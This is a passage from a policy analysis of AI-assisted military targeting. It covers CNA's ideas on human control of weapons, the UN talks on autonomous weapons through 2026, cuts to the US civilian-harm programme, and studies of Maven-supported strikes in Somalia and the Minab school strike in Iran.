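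Athena AI's makers and supporters describe it in ways that suggest what buyers want. In 2022 Roberson and colleagues presented it as a tool for identifying people and objects that may not be attacked. The Queensland Government's *Athena AI*, a profile of the company, begins with improving "combat capability" and goes on to faster decisions and the use of AI in finding targets. The two descriptions are compatible, because software that can recognize a civilian's car can usually recognize a military truck. If it saves a crew two minutes in identifying a target, commanders will decide whether the crew uses them to check for civilians or moves on to the next target.

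## The same arguments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

In April 2018, a month after CNA published *Redefining Human Control*, Lewis presented its argument to CCW delegates in Geneva. He spoke with Ekelhof and Matthew King, a US Air Force lawyer, at a side event, an informal session held alongside the official meetings. According to CNA (2018), he called the delegates' approach to human control too narrow because people are fallible, and he thought banning autonomous weapons would be a mistake. "You can actually create better humanitarian outcomes with AI," he said. Lewis has served on the US delegation, but Digital Watch reports that the speakers stressed that their views were their own.

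Published accounts of the talk misreported one of his main examples, the Uruzgan strike. CNA's press release dates it to 2003 instead of 2010 and says the drone crew failed to observe the children, although imagery analysts had reported children. Digital Watch wrote that a drone had falsely detected an ambush, as if the machine had made the judgment. Readers might conclude from these accounts that the crew needed a better camera or that people had trusted a machine too much. They would not learn that a correct report never reached the people who fired, which is the best reason in the case for looking beyond the decision to fire.

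Another CNA press release that week summed up the paper's advice as a shift from "process considerations" to "outcome considerations", meaning whether civilians die. This was Lewis's most distinctive request, because others in Geneva were already arguing for human control over more than the decision to fire.

### Influence and resemblance

Lewis's talk and his time on the delegation are the documented links between his work and the UN talks. They aren't evidence that any state adopted his ideas. States submit working papers under their own names, so the drafters can't be identified from the papers. Delegates were also already familiar with much of what he proposed. The Red Cross, for example, had asked them for similar limits on weapons a few months earlier.

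Heather Roff had made a similar argument even earlier. In CERL's *Magnifying human confusion*, which she wrote as a senior research analyst at CNA, Roff recalls working on "meaningful human control" with Richard Moyes of Article 36, who coined the phrase. In April 2016 they gave CCW delegates a briefing paper that placed human control at three levels: before, during and after a war. Roff says the phrase refers to the processes and rules that people create, and never meant physical control of a weapon, which nobody has even over an arrow after it leaves the bow.

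That December, Roff gave delegates a second paper, arguing that "meaningful human control" and the US phrase "appropriate human judgment" mean essentially the same thing. The Canadian defense department supported that paper, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported her work with Moyes, so neither is good evidence of CNA's influence. But they do show that Roff, who helped develop the campaigners' concept, shared Lewis's broad view of control two years before he published it.

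Roff treats the two phrases as equivalent, which works only for people who accept her reading. Others in the talks want a person to approve each engagement, and she complains that the standard for "meaningful" keeps changing. She also reports that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table. A phrase chosen for that purpose will mean different things to different delegations. Roff thinks the real dispute is over which tasks a commander may delegate to a machine, and neither phrase specifies those tasks.

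CNA appears to have played a small part in the latest round. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five working papers for the 2026 expert meetings, from Egypt, Turkey, the Red Cross, the meeting's chair and a group called the Human Flag Association. CNA is not on the list of side events either.

### The American case for humanitarian benefits

The United States made a case much like Lewis's in its own working papers. In March 2018 it submitted one on the humanitarian benefits of the technology, which described five ways to reduce the risk to civilians:

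- munitions that destroy or disable themselves;
- better awareness of where civilians are;
- better estimates of an attack's effects;
- automated identification, selection and engagement of targets;
- less need to fire immediately in self-defense.

Lewis made the second and third points himself, using pattern-of-life analysis and the Raqqa bridge as examples. He developed the fifth in his 2019 plan for the Navy. CNA's casualty records, which cover only human decisions, do not support the fourth.

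A second American paper, on human-machine interaction, said in August 2018 that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that states should take practical steps against unintended engagements. Lewis has nearly the same aim, but both he and the delegation could have taken it from Directive 3000.09, which had used this language since 2012. The dates do not show who influenced whom either, because the first American paper appeared in the same month as *Redefining Human Control*.

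In June 2021 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom joined the United States in a paper asking for examples of technology that reduces the risk to civilians. Eight months later, Lewis and Ilachinski published a study with many such examples. The study would have suited the six governments well, but a common interest is enough to explain the match, without assuming that any of them commissioned or requested it.

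Most of those examples have little bearing on whether states should ban or regulate autonomous weapons. Software that warns a crew about a child near the target does not select or attack anything, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict it. A state arguing against a treaty on humanitarian grounds would need evidence that weapons that fire without human approval harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

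Russia made the claim without such evidence at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, saying that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm. It also saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Treaty supporters fear that this kind of argument will delay rules indefinitely, since a state can always ask for more discussion of a benefit that nobody has measured. Lewis's version is more careful because he asks states to measure the results, but a state that wants no treaty can repeat his conclusion without that condition.

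### What supporters of a treaty want

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement in November 2026, according to JURIST. The experts' chair told Reuters, in an interview carried by ThePrint, that supporters argue existing law places duties on states and people, not on machines, which may leave nobody accountable for what a machine does. Austria told the September meeting that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

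The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants two rules that go beyond anything the experts had drafted. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. The second would allow the remaining ones to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. A house would not qualify, because it is a military objective only while fighters are using it.

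Although Lewis opposes a ban, his "crawl-walk-run" approach is similar to these rules because it also begins with targets that are military by nature. He would let states move on to harder targets if the results were good, whereas the ICRC would make the limit permanent.

CNA's cases give the ICRC's rules some support. The two rules would have barred an autonomous weapon from attacking the children at Kunar or the convoy at Uruzgan, however high a confidence score its software gave. But soldiers would still make such mistakes, and if machines ever became better than soldiers at recognizing civilians, the rules would also prevent autonomous weapons from reducing those mistakes. Nobody has shown that machines can recognize civilians better than soldiers do in combat, so the ICRC's caution is reasonable for now.

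Treaty supporters and CNA also agree on other points. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that in 2023 the UN experts called for legal compliance throughout a weapon's life, limits on its targets, duration and area of operation, and training for its operators. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, treats users' understanding of a weapon as part of human control. Lewis's complaint that the debate was only about pulling the trigger was fairer in 2018 than it is today.

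### The experts' text of September 2026

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on a "rolling text", as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called it. The group's mandate was to agree on elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. By the last day, more than 70 states supported the text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4.

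The report includes a definition of autonomous weapons, which the talks had lacked for more than a decade. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already described these weapons by what they can do without human intervention. Hours before the adoption, the chair explained that the final version applies to systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers meant them for, so a surveillance drone that could also choose and attack targets would count.

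The chair added that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people behind the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. Suppose a commander finds a column of ten tanks and sends a drone to attack it. On the chair's explanation, the drone apparently falls outside the definition for that attack, even if it decides which tank to hit first. If the commander instead tells the same drone to attack any tanks it finds in a valley, it falls inside the definition. That is hard to reconcile with a definition based on capability, since the drone is equally capable of both missions. This problem gives reason for the question "Consensus Without Agreement?", which ends the title of *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

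The exception fits Ekelhof's account of targeting, but it has the weakness she pointed out. Refugees may join the column on the road before the drone arrives, and the commander's earlier choice will not protect them.

The wording on control also changed. The December 2025 draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates had debated the meaning of that phrase at length in September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year after the draft, the wording had become "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked states to attach the word "human" to both nouns. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

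States already interpret the phrase loosely. Italy said that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey said that the phrase does not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Lewis could accept both readings. But under either one, a state could also claim that it had exercised control by approving the weapon's design and deploying it.

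### The late deletions

The draft that experts discussed that week was more specific. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), its paragraph on control called for a responsible chain of command, a way to deactivate the weapon, and limits on the type of target, area, time, scale and number of engagements. It would let only a human change the targets or the mission's parameters. An engineer or a commander could have used this list, and most of it matches CNA's advice.

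The United States and Russia then got several safeguards removed, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that they cut requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable. This happened on the last day, in a closed meeting without cameras or campaigners. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

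Other governments confirmed much of this a week later. Brazil said that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, and that its language on prohibitions was weaker. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. France wanted further work on testing, on legal reviews of modified weapons and on limits to a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

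Lewis would object to the deleted review of targets if it meant that a person had to approve every target just before an attack, because that rule would come close to banning autonomous weapons. But intelligence staff could also review targets days earlier, which is the kind of control he recommends, and he had warned against acting on a program's label without independent verification. A narrower wording might have kept the review without requiring that last-minute approval.

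The loss of predictability is harder to defend from CNA's point of view. Lewis worried that systems might change after testing, and no commander can set sensible limits for a weapon that behaves unpredictably. A partial substitute survived, since the chair said that the measures to reduce risk depend on people being able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The Pentagon's own directive contained several provisions similar to those that American diplomats had removed.

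### CNA's recommendations compared with the text

Compared with the chair's outline and the delegates' comments, the September report contains CNA's broad view of control but few of the measures for testing whether such control works.

| CNA's recommendation | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control beyond the decision to fire | Included, with measures for different stages of a weapon's life |
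| Limits on targets, place and time | Detailed in the draft; Panama says practical guidance on control is missing |
| Legal review of new weapons | Included, but not settled for weapons modified later |
| New methods of testing | Left for further work |
| Clear responsibility for attacks | Included in general terms |
| Sharing of national practice | Proposed by the United States and India for future talks |
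| Comparison of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons | Not in the chair's outline |
| Rules for AI that only supports targeting | Outside the definition |
| Use of AI to protect civilians | Not in the chair's outline |

The missing comparison of mistaken attacks matters most, because Lewis built his case on outcomes. Without it, a state can follow every procedure in the text and never find out whether its weapons kill more civilians than human soldiers would. A rule requiring this comparison would be hard to negotiate, though, because states would have to reveal figures that most of them keep secret.

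At the September meeting, the United States proposed that states regularly and voluntarily share how they carry out their legal obligations when they use these weapons. It called this a way to build confidence and inform later drafting. If those exchanges included the number of attacks and the number that harmed civilians, other states could begin to make Lewis's comparison. The United States did not offer such figures.

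Lewis's warning about software that supports targeting also remains unanswered, although campaigners now share it. In November the director of Stop Killer Robots said militaries were already using AI "in the targeting cycle". An agreement limited to autonomous weapons would not cover most of that use.

### The review conference of November 2026

In September the United States praised the experts' report, especially its explanation of why control and human judgment are needed to obey the law. This was a modest concession, because US policy avoids the word "control". But the United States also asked for several more years of technical and legal work, possibly in smaller groups, and in November it favored voluntary norms over a treaty.

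Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. A clear majority still supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, includes in its count states that were only open to negotiating one.

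Løvold, who favors a treaty, describes how the supporters gave way during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on November 21, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold blames both countries for the result, but in his account the final objections came from Russia.

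The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are understandable. The experts must now produce an actual instrument by the end of 2028, but any state can still stop it from becoming binding.

Løvold thinks that states serious about rules will have to look outside the CCW. One possibility is the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In late 2025 a large majority there supported further work toward negotiations, while the United States and Russia voted against. Singapore warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. States accepted that drawback when they negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban.

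## Civilian harm and autonomy in US defense policy, 2016 to 2026

The United States has separate policies on civilian harm and autonomous weapons. CNA's research mainly informed the policies on civilian harm, which apply to every attack, including those planned with the help of AI. Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, covers a much smaller part of the targeting process. When the Pentagon cut its civilian harm program in 2025, it therefore also lost much of its ability to notice when AI leads to mistaken attacks.

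### The 2016 executive order

*Executive Order 13732* (Obama, 2016) set out what US agencies should do about civilian casualties when they use force. Under Section 2, they should train people to protect civilians, take feasible precautions, investigate reported casualties using outside information as well as their own, and offer condolences or payments to victims' families. Section 3 required a yearly public count of strikes on terrorists outside "areas of active hostilities", and of the people these strikes killed. Section 4 required National Security Council staff to bring agencies together to discuss casualty trends.

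Lewis worked on the order as a State Department adviser, not as a CNA analyst. His CNA staff biography, *Larry Lewis, Ph.D*, credits him with having "authored" it, but in Just Security in 2019 he wrote only that he had helped to create it. Two of the order's sections do come from CNA's earlier work on Afghanistan. Section 2 started from a 2013 Joint Staff report, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, which Lewis wrote as CNA's representative at the Joint Staff. Section 4 copied the monthly monitoring of casualties in Afghanistan.

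The order had little force. Agencies had to follow Section 2 only "consistent with mission objectives", and nobody could go to court to enforce it. The order directed agencies to acquire technology that helps them avoid harming civilians, but a later clause left their buying priorities unchanged. Lewis noted that the casualty rate in Iraq and Syria rose sharply in 2017, a year after the order, and that nobody seemed to be doing the monitoring that Section 4 called for.

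President Trump revoked Section 3 in a March 2019 order (Federal Register, 2019). Lewis thought this mattered less than it seemed to, because Congress required the Pentagon to publish its own yearly casualty report, with more detail on places and injuries. But that report leaves out other agencies' strikes and doesn't estimate how many fighters died.

### The 2018 review and the 2022 Action Plan

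In late 2017, after press reports of rising casualties and poor investigations, Defense Secretary James Mattis prompted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to order an internal review. The reviewers finished in April 2018, but the public learned of the review only later. Just Security criticized its narrow scope, which left unanswered what was mainly causing civilian casualties and why the reported numbers had risen. CNA's method is meant to answer these questions. CNA says it has contributed to every US assessment of this kind, but does not specify its role in this one.

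The 2018 review changed policy mainly through the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which the Pentagon released in August 2022. According to *Civilian Harm* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the plan drew on nine studies and took up 61 of their 68 recommendations. The nine included the 2018 review, and CNA clearly contributed to at least two others, Lewis's 2013 report and RAND's assessment with CNA researchers. The Pentagon also consulted CNA while writing the plan, along with groups such as Airwars and Human Rights Watch.

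The plan had 11 objectives and 133 separate actions, due by September 2025, and called for 166 new posts. Several parts match failures that CNA had found in Iraq and Afghanistan:

- Red teams, whose job is to challenge other people's assumptions, would help staff avoid misidentification.
- Analysts would study the civilians around a target and the services they depend on.
- A shared data platform would record incidents from every command in the same format.
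- Commands would have civilian harm officers and common procedures for assessing reports.
- A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would collect lessons and pass them on.

None of the objectives was specifically about AI, but all of these measures could catch an AI system's mistakes. For example, a red team can question a target whether an analyst or software proposed it.

Congress established the Center in law, and the Army opened it in 2023. The Center trained 212 people from commands and other agencies and worked with CNA on a wargame about protecting civilians in a large Pacific war. The Pentagon's policy office had already asked CNA for Lewis and colleagues' 2024 study of large wars. CNA lists the Center as a client, so it has a financial interest in the Center's survival.

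The Stimson Center (2024) reported that the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the 166 posts by October 2024. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found six or seven of the objectives mostly complete by February 2025 (its summary and appendix give different counts). Slow hiring had delayed the rest, and the senior steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. The data platform was officially on schedule, but testers found it unusable.

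More fundamentally, GAO found that some officials did not know what would count as improvement, and the Pentagon rejected GAO's advice to set performance goals. By CNA's standard this was a serious flaw, because staff could have completed all 133 actions without anyone knowing whether fewer civilians were dying.

The plan also called for standard terms for how certain an identification is, another unfinished action that matters especially for AI. The Joint Staff put standard terms into its doctrine, which is advisory, and argued that the plan required no more. The DoD Inspector General objected that commands still had no common standard for how certain they must be of a target's identity. If software reports 80 percent confidence that a truck is hostile, one command may treat that as enough to attack and another may not.

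### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 predates CNA's AI center, but the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The revised version generally requires senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

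The officials check that the weapon meets the directive's standard of human judgment and works in realistic tests. They also check that it can stay within its commander's limits on time and place, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

Many weapons are exempt from the review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. It would probably cover Patriot, despite the 2003 shootdown. The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. It also added the geographic limit, a requirement to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and a working group to help officials with reviews.

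The directive reflects part of CNA's broad view of control. It covers design, testing, training and doctrine, and it requires new tests after a system changes, which addresses a problem Lewis raised in 2018 but did not solve. It has little on how staff choose targets, check intelligence or pass information between units, the steps that failed in the Uruzgan attack. It also does not require anyone to compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit civilians.

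AI that only recommends targets does not have to go through the senior review. Suppose software on an armed drone marks ten trucks and an operator chooses which one to attack. The drone counts as semi-autonomous under the directive, so the directive's general rules on design and testing apply but the review does not. If the same software runs on a computer at headquarters and sends its list to a pilot, the directive does not cover it because it is not part of a weapon system, even though the people in the trucks face the same danger.

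The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update that may change the definitions. Tan sees no need to overhaul them, though the wider definition that CSIS wants would close the gap. But a few senior officials could hardly review every program that sorts drone video, especially if engineers update the software every month. Investigating mistaken strikes and checking whether software contributed to them seems more practical, and the civilian harm program could have done this.

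### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed closing or greatly shrinking the Center. The Army also wanted to end the Action Plan and Instruction 3000.17, the Pentagon's policy on civilian harm. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center, and in June it proposed a budget that cut the program's funding and positions.

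According to the DoD Inspector General, Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but offices had long been acting as if he had. The Army stopped paying for the data platform and for red-team instructors. Many of the program's staff left or moved to other jobs. Officials told the Daily Herald that Pentagon leaders had in fact decided to shut the program down. Wes Bryant, who had led harm assessments at the Center, told The Intercept (2026) that what remained was "a shell on paper" and that the Inspector General's report was "completely whitewashed" because it ignored the decision to shut the program down.

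The Center's own figures support much of his description. Its staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department. That is a reduction of close to four-fifths, although the report puts it at about two-thirds. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one (Zhang, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, 2026).

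### The administration's reasons and its critics

In a December 2025 memo to the watchdog, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote that the Pentagon was obeying the law because it had named a senior official for civilian casualties and the Center still had full-time staff. He also wrote that the Center and the policy should reflect "the current leadership's priorities and direction". Hegseth has made "lethality" a top priority, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The Joint Staff argued that the Pentagon already complied with federal law on civilian harm and that the Action Plan was meant to expand those efforts.

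The DoD Inspector General answered that the law requires an official and a center and also gives them tasks, such as setting standards for recording harm and identifying its causes. The Inspector General therefore asked for a plan to carry out these tasks, though Colby saw no need for one.

Colby's memo does not address the military argument for keeping the program. Joint Staff and command officials told GAO that cutting it would increase the risk of failed strikes, wasted munitions and prolonged wars. CNA similarly argues that a crew that bombs the wrong car has also missed its target. An administration can still reasonably decide to do less than its predecessor planned, and GAO's findings would have justified reforming the program.

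Current and former officials told ProPublica that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. They may be right, but the program never ran in full and had no measure of its results. The effect of the cuts is also hard to judge because the three deadly strikes in Yemen that the Pentagon has acknowledged for 2025 took place in April, when the program was shrinking but still partly working. The Center advised Central Command during that campaign and planned to send people to help assess civilian harm, but the campaign ended first.

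In August 2026 Defense One reported that criticism might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the program. The next month a multinational group met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States had co-founded the effort but sent no delegation.

### The AI assistant

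The Center built a prototype AI assistant while it was losing staff. The Department of War says the assistant helps staff analyze information about the civilians in an area during operations, which is mostly work done before an attack. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes the assistant as a way to speed up assessments, which readers could take to mean investigations of past strikes.

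The Center made the assistant by giving its own reference material to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already used. It then tested the assistant with the Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven that commanders use to follow a battle. In an Army exercise, staff needed 97 percent less time to validate information about civilians. Three Army corps asked for improved versions. The Center also developed a map layer for Maven that shows where civilians are and what they depend on.

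Lewis and Ilachinski had recommended this kind of tool in 2022, so CNA's ideas were advancing in one part of the program while the rest was shrinking. The Center reports how much time the assistant saved but not how often it was wrong. If it overlooked a school, working faster would only get the error to planners sooner. The Center attributes the job cuts to new priorities, so its report doesn't support the idea that AI replaced those staff.

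AI may still be used to investigate casualties. The Center commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, another federally funded center, on assessing harm in a large war, when there may be too many incidents to examine one by one. The study recommended using AI to analyze the data. This would require the kind of records that the abandoned platform was supposed to hold.

### What the military can no longer learn

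CNA's method depends on people to find out what a strike hit, compare many incidents, and get the lessons to forces that can use them, and the cuts affected all of this work.

| What the Pentagon cut or stopped | What it contributed to learning |
|---|---|
| Civilian harm teams at the commands | Finding out whom a strike hit and handling reports from outside |
| The data platform | Comparing incidents from different commands |
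| Most of the Center's staff | Passing one command's lessons to another |
| Red-team instructors | Teaching staff to question a target before an attack |
| Steering committee meetings | Turning lessons into doctrine, training and spending |

The data platform may be the most important loss for AI, because several commands now use the same software. Suppose a fault in that software contributes to two mistaken strikes a year in each of five commands. Each command would see two accidents that seem unrelated, but an analyst with all ten records might notice that the software had mislabeled the same kind of truck each time. The platform would also have helped the Center with three of its nine legal purposes. The Center has been looking for a substitute among the Pentagon's existing systems.

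Losing investigators also lowers the official count of strikes that harmed civilians. If 40 strikes harm civilians and a full team confirms half of them, the official count is 20. If a much smaller team confirms only five of the same 40, the count falls by 75 percent. Commanders who trusted the count would conclude that the cuts had done no harm.

The Center saved its guidance and training material in an online library for Pentagon staff, and some commanders kept part of their teams. In 2025 the Center also completed a classified study of lessons from the Yemen campaign. The process for learning from operations therefore still exists, but with far fewer people to carry the lessons into training and doctrine.

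### The official count for 2025

In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025. Three air strikes in Yemen caused all of these casualties, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). An attack on the port of Ras Isa killed 80 people. Senator Reed's office, in *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, called the three strikes the deadliest such incidents the United States had caused in decades, until the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

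The report gives conflicting casualty figures for a strike near Saada. Its table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The official total uses the table's figures. If the text is right, the three strikes killed 132 people and injured 264.

The report also acknowledges nine more deaths from operations in 2018, eight of them in Al Baghdadi, Iraq. Investigators interviewed witnesses and visited the site in that case. They did neither for the three strikes in Yemen because the area was contested, and relied instead on intelligence, images and public sources. Central Command was still assessing 15 other reports from Yemen, so the total may rise. In *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, Zahn (2026) criticizes the military for leaving dozens of victims unaccounted for.

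The count includes no deaths from US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, as CBS News notes in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Southern Command, which runs operations in Latin America, reported no civilian casualties. The Pentagon calls its targets there "narco-terrorists" and does not count civilians who have lost their legal protection by taking part in hostilities, so the reported figure of zero depends partly on how the Pentagon classifies the dead. Southern Command also told Airwars that it had no infrastructure for handling reports of civilian casualties, according to Zhang.

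For CNA's purposes, the public report's worst omissions are the causes of civilian harm in the three strikes and the total number of strikes. Instruction 3000.17 says that assessments should identify causes, but the report does not say whether the attackers in Yemen misidentified people or hit civilians near a real target. Without the number of strikes, outsiders cannot calculate the civilian harm rate. The report also does not mention whether AI helped select any targets. It says the military decided against payments to the victims in all three cases but does not explain why. It nonetheless states that every operation in 2025 followed the practices in Section 2 of the 2016 order.

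### Pressure from Congress

In May 2026 the head of Central Command told senators that the command had one active civilian casualty investigation after using 13,629 munitions in its war in Iran. The number of investigations is a poor measure of civilian deaths because it also depends on how many people are available to investigate. In July Democratic lawmakers accused Hegseth of "gutting" the civilian harm program, according to The Intercept (2026).

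Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* urged lawmakers to respond to the inspector's findings, which it described as violations of policy and federal law. The inspector had written, more cautiously, that the department "may not comply". In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards for civilians.

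Congress has some control over the program, because the Pentagon cannot close the Center without a change in the law. But keeping the Center open guarantees little as long as Colby can argue that nine people satisfy that law. Lawmakers could settle the dispute by specifying the staff and records the Center needs for its legal tasks.

They could also return to Lewis's 2019 proposal that the Pentagon report on casualty trends quarterly. To answer CNA's questions, the reports would have to give the number of strikes and the cause of each harmful one. To cover AI, they would also have to record whether software proposed the target and what the person who approved it checked.

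## AI-supported strikes in Somalia and Iran

US forces have used AI to help them find targets since 2017, and their commanders say a person still makes every final decision to attack. Their strikes are therefore directly relevant to CNA's claim that harm often begins earlier in the targeting process, where the person giving final approval may not catch it. Most of the public evidence comes from a study of US strikes in Somalia and from reporting on a missile that hit a school in Minab, Iran.

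### From sensor data to a proposed target

Google, Project Maven's first technology partner, pulled out in 2018 after protests over its role in AI targeting, and the data company Palantir replaced it. As Shabibi (2026) explains in *Maven's dawn*, Maven has two main parts. One is a set of computer vision models that detect objects in images and video. The other is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings data from many sources onto one screen and helps staff plan attacks.

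Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and a Washington Post story, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), describe how staff use the system. Put together, the three accounts give roughly this sequence:

1. Drones, satellites, radar and written intelligence reports supply the data.
2. Computer vision models search the images and video for people, vehicles and other objects.
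3. The Maven Smart System combines these detections with the other data, so that staff can track a target or study the pattern of life around it.
4. A language model summarizes relevant documents. In the Iran war this was Anthropic's Claude.
5. The system suggests targets, gives their coordinates and ranks them by importance. It can also suggest weapons.
6. Analysts vet the targets, legal advisers review them, and a commander approves them, usually a three-star general or admiral.
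7. After an attack, AI tools help to evaluate the result.

Computer vision matters most for moving or unknown targets, such as a truck in Somalia. Fixed sites, such as a naval base in Iran, usually come from lists that analysts have compiled over many years, and Maven helps mainly by sorting and ranking them.

Accounts differ on how much the language model does. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

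### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 the US military brought Maven to Baledogle, an air base in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. The United States had been fighting al-Shabaab and other insurgents in the country for over a decade. Maven's models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they should have suited the terrain.

In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concluded that there was no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The date of Maven's arrival comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The counts are from Airwars, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars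 Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

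Maven may have helped increase the number of strikes, because its goals include finding more targets and finding them faster. But the number seems to depend more on who is president. According to figures in Common Dreams, Trump carried out 63 strikes in 2019 alone and Biden 51 in four years, although the Pentagon kept Maven under both presidents. With Trump back in office, US forces had carried out at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the start of December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

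The higher harm rate has other possible causes, several of which Shabibi names. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. There was little intelligence on the ground, and a senior Somali security official quoted in The Nation's *Death From Above* thought it was too little to justify any air strikes.

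These changes could have made Maven look harmful even if it was not. For example, if the looser rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes from 14 to 30 percent, and Maven brought it down to 20, the published figures would be the same.

The rise in the harm rate from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31) could also be due to chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least that large would still appear in roughly one in four comparisons.

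The two minimums in the study add up to 104 deaths in four years, which is more than Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign since 2007. Its archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars graded the reporting as at least "fair". The study probably includes weaker reports, unless Airwars has since revised its cases. Weaker reports would distort the comparison between the study's two periods if they were more common in one than in the other, for example because journalists paid more attention to Somalia as the strikes multiplied.

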